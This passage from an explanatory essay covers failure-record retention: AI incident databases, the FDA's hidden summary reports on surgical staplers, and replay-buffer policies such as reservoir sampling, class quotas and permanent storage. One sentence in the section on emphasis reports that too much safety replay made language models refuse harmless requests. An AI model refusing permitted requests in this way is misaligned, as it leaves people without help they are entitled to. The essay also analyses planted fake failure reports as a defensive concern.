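People also need to be able to find the records that are kept. At the time of the review, 214 incidents (at most 29% of the total) had classifications under a scheme for types of harm from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and 188 (about 25%) had classifications under GMF.

Suppose three incidents in the archive involve the same rare failure. If editors had chosen at random which incidents to classify by harm, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that none of the three was classified, and a search by type of harm would then miss them all. A full-text search might still find them if the reader guessed the right words.

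Missing and duplicate tags can also distort incident counts. Many older incidents lack a tag for the AI system involved, and Atherton and McGregor don't require editors to add one when they revise the record for another reason. When editors merge two tags for the same company, that company's total can rise without any new incident. Atherton and McGregor also caution researchers not to assume that there were no incidents because there are no records, and not to treat counts as safety rates without knowing how much people used each system.

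Other collections use different methods, so their totals aren't directly comparable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor, and the AIAAIC repository covers incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms. Both draw on much the same public reports. The OECD's term "hazard" is roughly equivalent to "issue" in the AI Incident Database, and Paeth and colleagues plan to align the two. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database covers a single type of event, so its editors can apply specialist knowledge to many similar cases.

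### Summaries of known events

Unlike any of these AI collections, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to process hundreds of thousands of reports a year. Its experience shows what can go wrong when an organisation treats repeat reports as redundant.

The FDA requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Many of the malfunction reports therefore describe near misses. The reports normally go into a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and engineers search for signs of safety problems.

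By the late 1990s, the FDA was receiving thousands of reports each month and had about 15 staff members reviewing them. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News (*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*) that many were so similar that reading them one at a time was "mind-numbing". Under alternative summary reporting, a manufacturer could ask for an exemption and send the agency a periodic spreadsheet of known problems instead of individual reports. Kessler said this let reviewers look quickly for new problems and for spikes in old ones.

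The FDA granted 108 exemptions from 1997 onwards. When Jeff Shuren, then director of its device centre, ended the programme, he explained the case for the exemptions in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He wrote that the summaries covered well-understood events, often ones already described on the product's label, and freed reviewers to concentrate on new dangers.

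This is a sensible way to use limited attention. If 15 people have to read 5,000 nearly identical accounts of a jammed device, they may not have time to read the one account of a device that caught fire. The summaries also preserved the number of events, at least for the agency's own reviewers.

But the spreadsheets didn't go into MAUDE, and few people outside the agency knew they existed. KFF Health News found that manufacturers had filed at least 1.1 million reports this way since 2016. The annual number rose from 431,000 in 2014 to 481,000 in 2017. Robert Califf, who led the FDA for part of that period, said he had never heard of the programme.

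### Surgical staplers

Surgeons use staplers to cut and seal tissue inside the body. If one fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death within minutes. Staplers malfunctioned so often that they were among the first devices whose incident reports could be summarised.

In 2016, MAUDE received 84 public reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions from manufacturers, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. MAUDE therefore held fewer than 1% of the total. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation, searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

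Larger figures came out later, but they cover different devices and periods:

| Reports | Period | Malfunctions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staplers, public reports | 2016 | 84, including injuries | Not included |
| Staplers, hidden summaries | 2016 | Nearly 10,000 | Not included |
| Staplers and staples, individual reports | January 2011 to March 2018 | Over 32,000 | 366 |
| Staplers and staples, individual reports and summaries | January 2011 to December 2018 | About 110,000 | 412 |

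The third row comes from FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019), which also counts more than 9,000 serious injuries. MedTech Dive reported the figures in the last row. The last row covers nine more months, so the difference between the two rows isn't the number of summaries.

The public database contained tens of thousands of individual reports, but few appeared under staplers because most carried the product code for staples. The FDA believed that many of these problems were primarily due to the stapler, since a staple forms properly only if the stapler works. Manufacturers had filed these reports individually and publicly, not in summaries, but a surgeon who searched only the stapler code would still have missed them because of how they were classified.

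### How summaries can hide a rise

Suppose a stapler malfunctions 100 times a quarter and one malfunction in 200 is fatal. A manufacturing fault then raises malfunctions to 150 a quarter. If doctors can see only the reports of deaths, they will see an average of 0.75 reports a quarter, up from 0.5.

That change is almost impossible to notice. Random variation gives a count of independent events a standard deviation of about the square root of its average. After 32 quarters, doctors would expect 16 deaths at the old rate and 24 at the new one. The difference is

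(24 − 16) / √16 = 2 standard deviations,

which is roughly the point at which a rise starts to look like more than chance. It takes eight years to get there, and by then the fault has caused eight extra deaths on average. The malfunctions give a much faster warning. In the first quarter alone, the difference is

(150 − 100) / √100 = 5 standard deviations.

Records of common, mostly harmless malfunctions are therefore the best early evidence that the rare fatal ones are becoming more frequent, but only if the share of malfunctions that are fatal stays about the same. A fault that made malfunctions deadlier without making them more common would show up only in the deaths.

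Clinical studies suggest that most stapler malfunctions resemble near misses. In a review of 30 studies cited by the FDA, 75.8% of malfunctions had no major consequences for the patient, while 9.7% caused heavy bleeding, 10.5% caused the surgeon to switch to open surgery, and 4.0% caused both.

A doctor in this example could see the danger from the quarterly total, without 150 separate accounts, so the FDA could have published that total and still saved its reviewers' time. From 2017 it did something close to this by requiring manufacturers to file a public "companion" report in MAUDE with the number of events in each summary.

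Report totals can rise without a device becoming less safe, for example because surgeons are performing more operations. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* notes that nobody can calculate incidence rates from MAUDE because it doesn't include the number of devices in use. Changes in the reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Most of that increase probably came from the new way of filing, but someone who saw only the public reports would have concluded that the staples had become much more dangerous.

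### Exceptions for severity

Manufacturers with an exemption still had to report deaths individually. This is a severity exception, a rule that keeps the worst events out of the summaries however well the regulator understands them. Serious injuries could still be summarised, so a patient who survived with brain damage might appear only in a summary spreadsheet.

Manufacturers did not always have to report deaths individually. According to *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019), the FDA said the summaries excluded possible device-related deaths "except for limited circumstances". KFF Health News found that separate exemptions let some manufacturers combine reports of deaths they had learned of from patient registries. One filing for an Edwards Lifesciences heart valve covered 297 deaths, and one for Abbott's MitraClip, another heart device,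 covered 347. Edwards argued that the registry tracked every patient and that combined filings prevented duplicates. That may well be true, but a reader who counted reports would count each filing once, however many deaths it covered.

Lawsuits led to similar compression. Makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file one injury report with a spreadsheet attached, and one such spreadsheet listed 1,175 injuries. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot reported about 1,400 alleged injuries in the same way, some of them nearly ten years old.

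The replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, began in 2018. Manufacturers of more than 5,600 types of device were eligible, and their summaries are public. The main differences from the old programme are in what a summary may contain and who can read it:

| | Old programme before 2017 | Old programme, 2017–2019 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Individual reports, with limited exceptions | Individual reports, with limited exceptions | Individual reports |
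| Serious injuries | Summaries allowed | Summaries allowed | Individual reports |
| Malfunctions | Summaries allowed | Summaries allowed | Summaries allowed for eligible devices |
| Public total of summarised events | No | Yes | Yes |

Each summary covers one combination of brand, model and type of problem, according to FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. A manufacturer therefore can't hide a bad model by combining its reports with those of good ones.

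The FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024) sets out the detailed conditions. A manufacturer must file an individual report the first time a new type of malfunction occurs in a device. During most recalls, and after any event that requires urgent action to prevent substantial harm, it must also go back to individual reports for malfunctions of the same kind. The FDA can demand individual reports at other times if it sees a threat to public health. Device types less than two years old generally don't qualify for summaries.

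Severity isn't always clear when a manufacturer files a report. A leaking row of staples may look like a malfunction on the day of the operation but lead to a fatal infection a week later. If a manufacturer learns that a summarised event caused a death or serious injury, it has 30 days to file an individual report. It must also reduce the total in the summary by one so that nobody counts the event twice.

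These conditions protect both the first case and the worst cases, which is more than the old programme did, but they depend on the manufacturer's judgement. If a company files an unfamiliar malfunction under an existing problem code, the event is added to a total and gets no individual report. Summaries are also slower. A manufacturer that learns of a malfunction on 1 January may report it as late as 30 April, whereas an individual report is due within 30 days.

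The FDA considers quarterly summaries as effective as individual reports for monitoring the eligible devices. It receives more than two million reports a year, most of them about malfunctions, so returning to individual reports for everything would recreate the problem Kessler was trying to solve.

### Deletion and concealment

The FDA kept the stapler summaries and its reviewers could read them, whereas the investigators of a near miss found that the cockpit recorder had recorded over it. But Kwazneski and other surgeons could not read the summaries, and they relied on what they could find to choose a stapler and prepare for a failure. Anyone who learned of a summary could request the details under freedom of information law, but an answer could take up to two years.

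Concealment also affected people who use the data to build safety tools. Homa Alemzadeh, a computer engineer at the University of Virginia, was using MAUDE to develop software that detects errors during robotic surgery, or before they happen. She hadn't known about the exemptions. In her data, the filing on 1,400 alleged injuries would have looked like one event.

The FDA itself had the records. In 2004, the FDA official S. Lori Brown reported in an article that stapler makers had filed more than 5,100 reports in the first 28 months of summaries. The agency also says it issued several warnings about staplers over the years. Yet staplers stayed in the lowest-risk class, which needs no FDA review before sale. The agency did not propose moving staplers for internal use to a higher class until April 2019, and it completed the change in 2021.

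Secrecy may have contributed to the delay. The FDA can use only publicly available evidence to reclassify a device, and its 2019 proposal counted the individual reports but not the summaries. The agency could have used other evidence, including published studies and recalls, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. A regulator can also have many records and fail to act on them.

Concealed reports, unlike deleted ones, can still be released. In June 2019 the FDA revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and released the summaries filed since 1999. Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database* put the number of reports at more than 6 million, while KFF Health News gave it as 5.7 million. Researchers could then study the reports, but the release came too late to help patients whose surgeons had chosen a stapler without seeing them.

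The reports were still awkward to use. The FDA kept them separate from MAUDE, and Lenz (2019), in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*, noted that they were available only as compressed files, one for each year. A surgeon with a question about one stapler would have had to download and search about 20 files.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, and it plans to move historical data into the system. This should make existing records easier to find. But the launch didn't change what device makers have to submit (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026), so the new system can't supply details that a manufacturer left out of a summary.

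## Reserving space for rare failures

The FDA reserved a place for the worst events by requiring manufacturers to report deaths individually, even when they could summarise other events. A developer can do something similar in a replay buffer. In the earlier stream of a million records, reserving 20 of the buffer's 1,000 places keeps all 20 failures, whereas reservoir sampling would keep 0.02 of them on average. The random sample of ordinary records shrinks from 1,000 to 980, which raises the sampling error of an average from that sample by only about 1%.

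Reserving space works only if something recognises rare failures when they arrive and someone has guessed how much space they will need. Several policies try to work without some of this information.

### Quotas by class

The simplest quota divides k places equally among C classes, so each class gets k/C. When a record arrives, the program stores it if its class has a free place. If not, the program uses reservoir sampling or some other rule to decide whether the new record replaces a stored one of the same class. Ordinary records therefore can't displace failures, however many arrive.

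Fixed quotas waste space early on. If a developer expects ten classes and only two have appeared, 80% of the buffer is empty. The program can avoid this by recalculating the shares whenever a new class appears.

The rule for deleting entries within a quota also matters. *ExpReS-VLA* (2025) describes a robot-control system with 50 places for successful attempts and 50 for failed ones. Successes can't displace failures, but each half deletes its oldest entry when it is full, so the 51st failure overwrites the first.

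Classes don't have to get equal shares of the stored data. *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss based replay buffer updates* steers the mix of classes in the buffer towards a chosen target, and DRoP gives more places to classes with higher error rates. A developer could also set the target according to how severe each type of failure is.

### Balanced reservoir sampling

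Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Experience Replay*, start from the risk that a small random buffer leaves out whole classes. For C equally common classes and k places, they give the probability of leaving out at least one class as

(1 − 1/C)ᵏ.

With 100 classes and 200 places, the probability that a given class is missing is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, about 13 of the 100 classes will therefore be missing, and at least one almost certainly will be.

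Their remedy, balanced reservoir sampling, changes one step of the ordinary algorithm:

1. Store records until the buffer is full.
2. Admit record number t with probability k/t, as before.
3. If the record gets in, find the class with the most records in the buffer.
4. Overwrite a random record of that class, instead of a random record from the whole buffer.

Buzzega and colleagues compared the balanced version with the ordinary one on 1,020 records from six equal classes, with room to keep 12. Ideally, each class would keep two records. The mean squared difference from two was 0.28 with the balanced version and 1.64 with the ordinary one.

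The effect on accuracy was small. With 200 places, and after three other improvements to training, the balanced version raised accuracy from 51.0% to 52.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.3% to 20.6% on CIFAR-100. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it raised accuracy from 74.2% to 74.7% after two of the same improvements. The classes within each dataset are the same size, so there was little imbalance to correct.

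For rare failures, the weakness is in step 2. The algorithm protects a failure that is already in the buffer, but a newcomer has the same chance of getting in as under ordinary reservoir sampling. A failure that arrives as record number 500,000 has a chance of 1 in 500. Since about 7,900 of the million records ever enter a buffer with 1,000 places, the expected number of failures that get in is

20 × 7,900 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.16.

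Once rare failures are stored, they stay in memory because ordinary records are always the largest class. That is eight times the 0.02 under ordinary reservoir sampling, but the chance of losing all 20 is still 85%.

### Admitting every record of a small class

Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, published a different algorithm that closes this gap. In class-balancing reservoir sampling, a class counts as full once it has been the largest in memory, and it stays full from then on. When the memory has no free places:

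1. If a new record's class is not full, the program always stores the record and overwrites a random one from the largest class.
2. If the class is full, the new record replaces a random one from its own class with probability (records of the class in memory) / (records of the class seen so far).

Chrysakis and Moens prove that the memory keeps every record of any class with fewer than k/C records. If the stream contains only two classes, failures and everything else, that limit is 500, so all 20 failures stay in memory. Nobody has to specify the number of classes or their frequencies in advance, but every record needs a correct class label.

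The streams used to test the method included all the examples from some classes and as few as 1% from others. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Places | Reservoir sampling | Class-balancing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 67.9 | 83.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 500 | 64.1 | 75.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 54.7 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 28.1 | 40.2 |

Training drew records of scarce classes more often under both rules, so the gap is unlikely to come from those records going unused. Reservoir sampling had kept too few different examples of these classes. The other rule's advantage shrank as memory grew, falling on Fashion-MNIST from 12.8 points with 100 places in memory to 1.9 points with 5,000.

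More recent gains from balancing are smaller. Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026), in *Beyond Class Marginals*, compared ordinary and balanced reservoir sampling on streams in which the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. On CIFAR-100, balancing cut the spread in stored records per class from a factor of 15.4 to 1.02 and raised accuracy by 1.9 points, a relative gain of about 20% because accuracy started below 10%. On Tiny-ImageNet, balancing raised accuracy by 1.0 point. When all classes were equally common, the difference was 0.15 points and could have been chance.

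Even a class with its fair share of places can go unused for a long time. Dai and colleagues simulated a memory with 200 classes from which training drew eight at random per step. Each class came up every 25 steps on average, but the longest wait in 3,000 steps was 263. They then had the program shuffle the list of classes and work through all of it before reshuffling. The average stayed the same, and the longest wait fell to 49. With b classes per step, the limit is

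2 × ⌈C/b⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The worst case is a class that comes first in one pass and last in the next. In networks trained from scratch, with ordinary reservoir storage, this schedule raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points over independent draws. Pretrained networks that replayed 32 examples per step gained nothing on the uneven streams. The schedule costs almost nothing, though, and it makes sure that training regularly returns to every class in memory.

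### Covering the range of inputs

Coverage methods try to protect unusual records without relying on class labels. In their survey, Moser and colleagues define coverage as the share of the data that lies within a chosen distance of some stored record. One method, k-center, picks the records that make the largest remaining gap as small as possible:

minimise, over possible selections, the largest distance from any record to its nearest stored record.

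Suppose the 20 failures form a tight cluster at a distance of 10 from everything else, and every other record is within 3 of a stored one. The failures are then the farthest from any stored record, so k-center stores one of them. The other 19 are now close to a stored record, so k-center gives them no priority. But if the data also included a faulty sensor reading at a distance of 50, k-center would store that first.

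The coverage rule that Isele and Cosgun tested works on a stream because it overwrites the records that have the most close neighbours in memory.

Other coverage methods add up how well the selection represents each record instead of looking at the worst case:

score = Σ over all records of (similarity to the most similar stored record).

Rare failures score poorly under this formula. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, storing one of the 20 failures can add at most 20 to the score. An ordinary record that improves the similarity of 100,000 others by 0.001 adds 100, so the system stores it instead.

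*CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested this type of coverage on CIFAR-100, with only 100 places for 100 classes and embeddings from a frozen pretrained network. The results fit that calculation. The table shows average accuracy in percent on three kinds of stream.

| How the program fills the memory | Equal classes | Unequal classes | Some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0 | 44.7 | 58.8 |
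| Random, with class quotas | 59.5 | 52.9 | 59.4 |
| Coverage, no quotas | 59.8 | 46.3 | 61.4 |
| Coverage within class quotas | 60.0 | 55.1 | 61.4 |
| Coverage within quotas, weighted by density | 61.5 | 54.9 | 62.1 |

On the unequal stream, quotas added 8.2 points to random selection, while coverage alone added 1.6. Using coverage within the quotas added another 2.2. Coverage may help within quotas because, as *D-CBRS* (2022) points out, class-balancing reservoir sampling implicitly treats every record of a class as equally informative. A quota for "braking failures" could fill up with records of worn brake pads and miss the only software fault.

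The density weighting in the last row is a bad idea for a failure that has happened only once. It multiplies an example's value by

exp(−(r − μ)² / 2σ²),

where r is the distance to a nearby neighbour, μ the average of that distance and σ its standard deviation. An example three standard deviations more isolated than average gets a weight of exp(−4.5), or about 1%. The weighting is meant to avoid both redundant and isolated examples, and it can't tell an isolated failure from an isolated error.

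A system can also measure the distance between examples by their effects on the model. Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, keep examples whose gradients point in different directions. They tested this on MNIST streams in which one task had 2,000 examples and the other four had 200 each. With memory for 300 examples, average accuracy was 78.0%, against 69.1% for reservoir sampling. But on Chrysakis and Moens's uneven version of CIFAR-100, the gradient method scored 23.0% and reservoir sampling 28.1%. The gradient method also took about ten times as long to run as the other methods.

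Aljundi and colleagues explicitly exclude outliers from their analysis. This is a serious gap for rare failures, because a mislabeled example can push the weights in the opposite direction from similar examples labeled correctly. The rule would then treat the labeling mistake as valuable variety.

### Sampling by sensitivity

The sensitivity of a record is the largest share of the total loss that it could account for under any model:

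s(x) = max over models of (loss on x / total loss on all records).

The program draws records with probability proportional to s(x). Nobody can check every possible model, so the version that Moser and colleagues describe takes the maximum over the states of one model at different points in training. Because the score is a maximum, a failure keeps it after the model has learned that failure, which avoids the main problem with late difficulty scores.

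Suppose the model at some point has a loss of 0.01 on each ordinary record and 10 on each of the 20 failures. The total loss is then about 10,200, and each failure has a sensitivity of 10/10,200, or about 0.001. Suppose also that no ordinary record ever accounts for more than two millionths of the total. In 1,000 draws, the program will pick failures about ten times and get about eight different ones.

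Adding 30,000 wrong labels on which the model also has a loss of 10 raises the total loss to about 310,000 and lowers the sensitivity of each failure to 0.00003. The expected number of failures in 1,000 draws falls to 0.2, while about 326 of the draws go to wrong labels. Moser and colleagues similarly warn that outliers with extreme sensitivity can dominate the selection, and add that exact sensitivities can require a lot of computation for complex models.

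### Unbiased averages and deliberate emphasis

Once a buffer holds more failures than a random sample would, the developer has to decide how much each record should count in training. The standard statistical correction is the inverse-probability weight:

weight = 1 / probability that the record was kept.

With 20 reserved places, every failure has a weight of 1. An ordinary record was kept with probability 980/999,980, so its weight is about 1,020. The weights add up to a million, the number of records in the stream, and the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the average over the stream.

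But the failures then make up only 0.002% of the total weight. If the loss is 5 on each failure and 0.1 on each ordinary record, the weighted average is 0.1001. Learning all 20 failures perfectly would lower that average by only 0.0001, so the failures barely affect the training objective even though the buffer stores them.

If all 1,000 records count equally, the average loss is 0.198 and the failures account for about half of it. This average is a biased estimate of performance on the stream, but training on it will give the failures substantial weight.

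A developer who cares about harm can choose the emphasis on purpose:

weight = severity / probability that the record was kept.

Suppose an ordinary mistake has a severity of 1 and a failure has a severity of 10,000.

| Weighting | Weight of a failure | Weight of an ordinary record | Failures' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased for the stream | 1 | 1,020 | 0.002% |
| All records equal | 1 | 1 | 2% |
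| By severity | 10,000 | 1,020 | 17% |

The last row also gives an unbiased estimate, but of harm-weighted loss instead of average loss. Estimating how often a product goes wrong requires the first row, while training it to avoid deaths is a good reason to prefer the third. Someone has to choose the figure of 10,000 by judgement, because no algorithm can supply it.

Emphasis has a price. A model that sees failures far more often than they occur will overestimate their probability, as the danger buffer's fear model did, and too much safety replay made language models refuse harmless requests. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, accordingly say that oversampling rare events requires recalibrating the model's probabilities. With equal weights in our example, the correction is

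true odds = model's odds / 1,020.

If a well-trained model outputs a 50% probability of failure, the odds are 1 to 1, and the corrected probability is about 0.1%. That may still be high enough to justify braking, but whoever sets the threshold should use the corrected probability.

### Permanent storage of confirmed severe failures

The strictest protection takes the decision to delete away from the program. It could work like this:

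1. The program copies any record that may show a severe failure into a holding area, with all its original detail.
2. A person checks that the event really happened and how much harm it did or nearly did.
3. If the harm is above a set threshold, the record moves to a protected store from which the program can't delete.
4. Training draws from that store at a fixed rate.
5. Someone reviews the stored records at regular intervals and can withdraw one from training.

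A record in reserved space stays whether or not the model has learned it, which selection by difficulty score cannot guarantee. The closest thing to an experimental test is the danger buffer that kept every catastrophe in Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, games in which a program could identify catastrophes without a reviewer.

The store also grows. At our failure rate, a service that handles ten million records a year would confirm 200 failures a year and fill all 1,000 places in five years. Disk space is usually cheap enough to keep the store outside the replay budget. Training time is the tighter limit, so a developer might keep every confirmed failure but draw a fixed share of each training batch from the store.

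A reasonable argument against keeping failures permanently is that the records can become outdated. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains a language model to recover when its own reasoning turns unsafe. Its buffer stores a request together with the reasoning up to the first unsafe step, and deletes the oldest entries first because reasoning from an outdated version of the model no longer matches how the current one goes wrong. This is a good reason to replace the old reasoning but a much weaker reason to delete the request, since a developer can give the same request to the current model and record what it does.

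In their paper on world models, which predict the results of actions, Ma and colleagues want memory to favour failures, near misses and recoveries with serious consequences, but also to remain open to revision, because new sensors or traffic rules can make old experience misleading. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. A system can meet both aims if it keeps the records permanently but can stop training on them. For example, a crash caused by a sensor that the company has since replaced may no longer belong in the replay buffer, but an investigator may still need the record.

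### The policies compared

| Policy | What it must know in advance | What it protects | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | Nothing | The overall mix of records | Almost none | Loses nearly all rare failures |
| Fixed class quotas | Each record's class and the list of classes | Small classes from large ones | Empty places until a class appears | Shares become too small as classes multiply |
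| Balanced reservoir sampling | Each record's class | Small classes already in memory | Almost none | Turns most late failures away |
| Class-balancing reservoir sampling | Each record's class | Every record of a class below its equal share | Almost none | Misses unlabelled failures |
| Coverage | A useful measure of similarity | Unusual inputs | Many comparisons between records | Keeps noise and misses failures that look ordinary |
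| Sensitivity | Losses on every record during training | Records that some version of the model handles badly | Scoring the whole dataset | Outliers take the places |
| Permanent storage | Which failures are real and severe | Confirmed failures, even after the model learns them | Human review and a growing store | Keeps outdated or planted records |

### Failures without labels

Most of these policies rely on someone or something recognising the failure. Suppose an automatic detector catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary records, which would be an excellent detector by most standards. In our stream it flags 16 failures and about 1,000 harmless records. If all of them compete at random for 20 reserved places, the expected number of real failures kept is

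20 × 16 / 1,016 ≈ 0.3.

If people check the flagged records first, at two minutes each, the work takes about 34 hours and all 16 failures among them fit in the reserved space. The four failures that the detector missed count as ordinary records, so each has about a 0.1% chance of being kept.

Labels can also arrive late. A customer may complain three weeks after a bad decision, and a quota doesn't help if the record has already been deleted. A developer can guard against this by keeping every record for a fixed period before applying the retention rule. That period has to be longer than the usual delay before someone reports a problem.

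### Too few examples, replayed too often

A network may train on a reserved failure thousands of times. Buzzega and colleagues estimate that in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, with memory for 500 examples, the network trained on an early example about 5,000 times. A network can memorise such an example without learning to recognise the next failure of the same kind.

Their most effective remedy was to store the original image and apply a new random change, such as a crop or a flip, each time it was used in training. With room for 200 images, this raised accuracy from 24.1% to 44.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.7% to 13.9% on CIFAR-100, far more than balancing the classes did. But these changes only vary the failures already stored. If all 20 failures happened at night, cropping the images won't produce an example in daylight.

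A developer can check for memorisation by keeping some failures out of training and testing the model on them, though a small test has little statistical power. If the model trains on 15 of the 20 failures and handles the other five correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 45%.

### Planted records

Policies that reserve extra space for rare records also reserve it for fake ones. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 false failure reports to the stream. Under reservoir sampling, they take up about one of the memory's 1,000 places, in line with their share of the stream. Under class-balancing reservoir sampling with two classes, the failure class now has 1,020 records and can fill half of the memory. About 490 of those 500 places go to fakes, and only about ten of the 20 real failures stay. With a fixed quota of 20 places for failures, the fakes displace fewer other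 records, but the expected number of real failures kept drops to 0.4.

Limiting how many places one source can fill makes this harder, unless the attacker controls many sources. Outside confirmation is a stronger defence, and it matters most for permanent storage, where a fake that gets past the reviewer will stay until someone notices it.

### When categories multiply

Equal quotas shrink as the number of categories grows. With 1,000 places, the 20 failures are certain to fit only if there are at most 50 categories. A company that sorts its records by ten types of harm, ten products and ten languages has 1,000 categories and one place for each.

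*Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) states that methods that store a fixed number of examples per class usually need up to 100 to stay competitive, and that accuracy drops by about 20% when the number falls to around 20. At 100 per class, a buffer that holds 1,000 examples can cover only ten classes. Records that belong to several categories at once, which *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) studies, make quotas harder to apply because the system needs a rule for which quota each record counts toward.

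Kang and Lee (2024) tested far more categories in *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions*. In one experiment, a language model learned the meanings of words in context, with each of 20,399 words as a separate task. A few words had many examples and most had few. Final accuracy with a standard optimizer was 74.5% for reservoir sampling and 69.4% for A-GEM, which gives every task equal space. In a second experiment, with 1,000 tasks made of questions about pictures, accuracy was 67.4% for reservoir sampling and 64.6% for A-GEM.

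This is only weak evidence against equal quotas, because A-GEM also uses its memory differently. It blocks changes that would raise the average loss on stored examples instead of training on those examples directly. The accuracy figure also weights each task by its number of test examples, so a rare word hardly affects it. But with 20,399 tasks, equal shares of any modest buffer would be tiny, whatever the training method.

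A company with 1,000 categories could instead guarantee 20 places to each of the ten that could lead to a death. That would take 200 places and leave 800 for everything else.

### Keeping a random share

Several recent systems fill part of their memory with a random sample and the rest with examples chosen another way. *ARROW* (2026), a method for agents that learn to predict their environment, uses half of its memory for the most recent 262,000 observations and half for a random sample of all observations so far. *H2C* (2025) and *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025), which both predict how vehicles will move, combine a random sample with examples chosen for their variety.

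Keeping a random sample of records lets the model continue training on ordinary cases, which limits the excess caution that a memory full of disasters can cause. An attacker also has less influence over a random sample than over one that favours strange records.

A random share can reveal problems that nobody thought to define as a category. If reviewers examine 500 randomly chosen records, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of the stream. They have only a 1% chance of seeing any of our 20 failures, so this check will probably miss the rarest problems.

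It also makes the inverse-probability weights possible, because they require every record to have had a known, nonzero chance of being kept. A rule that always keeps the highest-scoring records gives the others no chance, and if it never keeps a certain kind of record, no weighting of the records it kept can correct for that.
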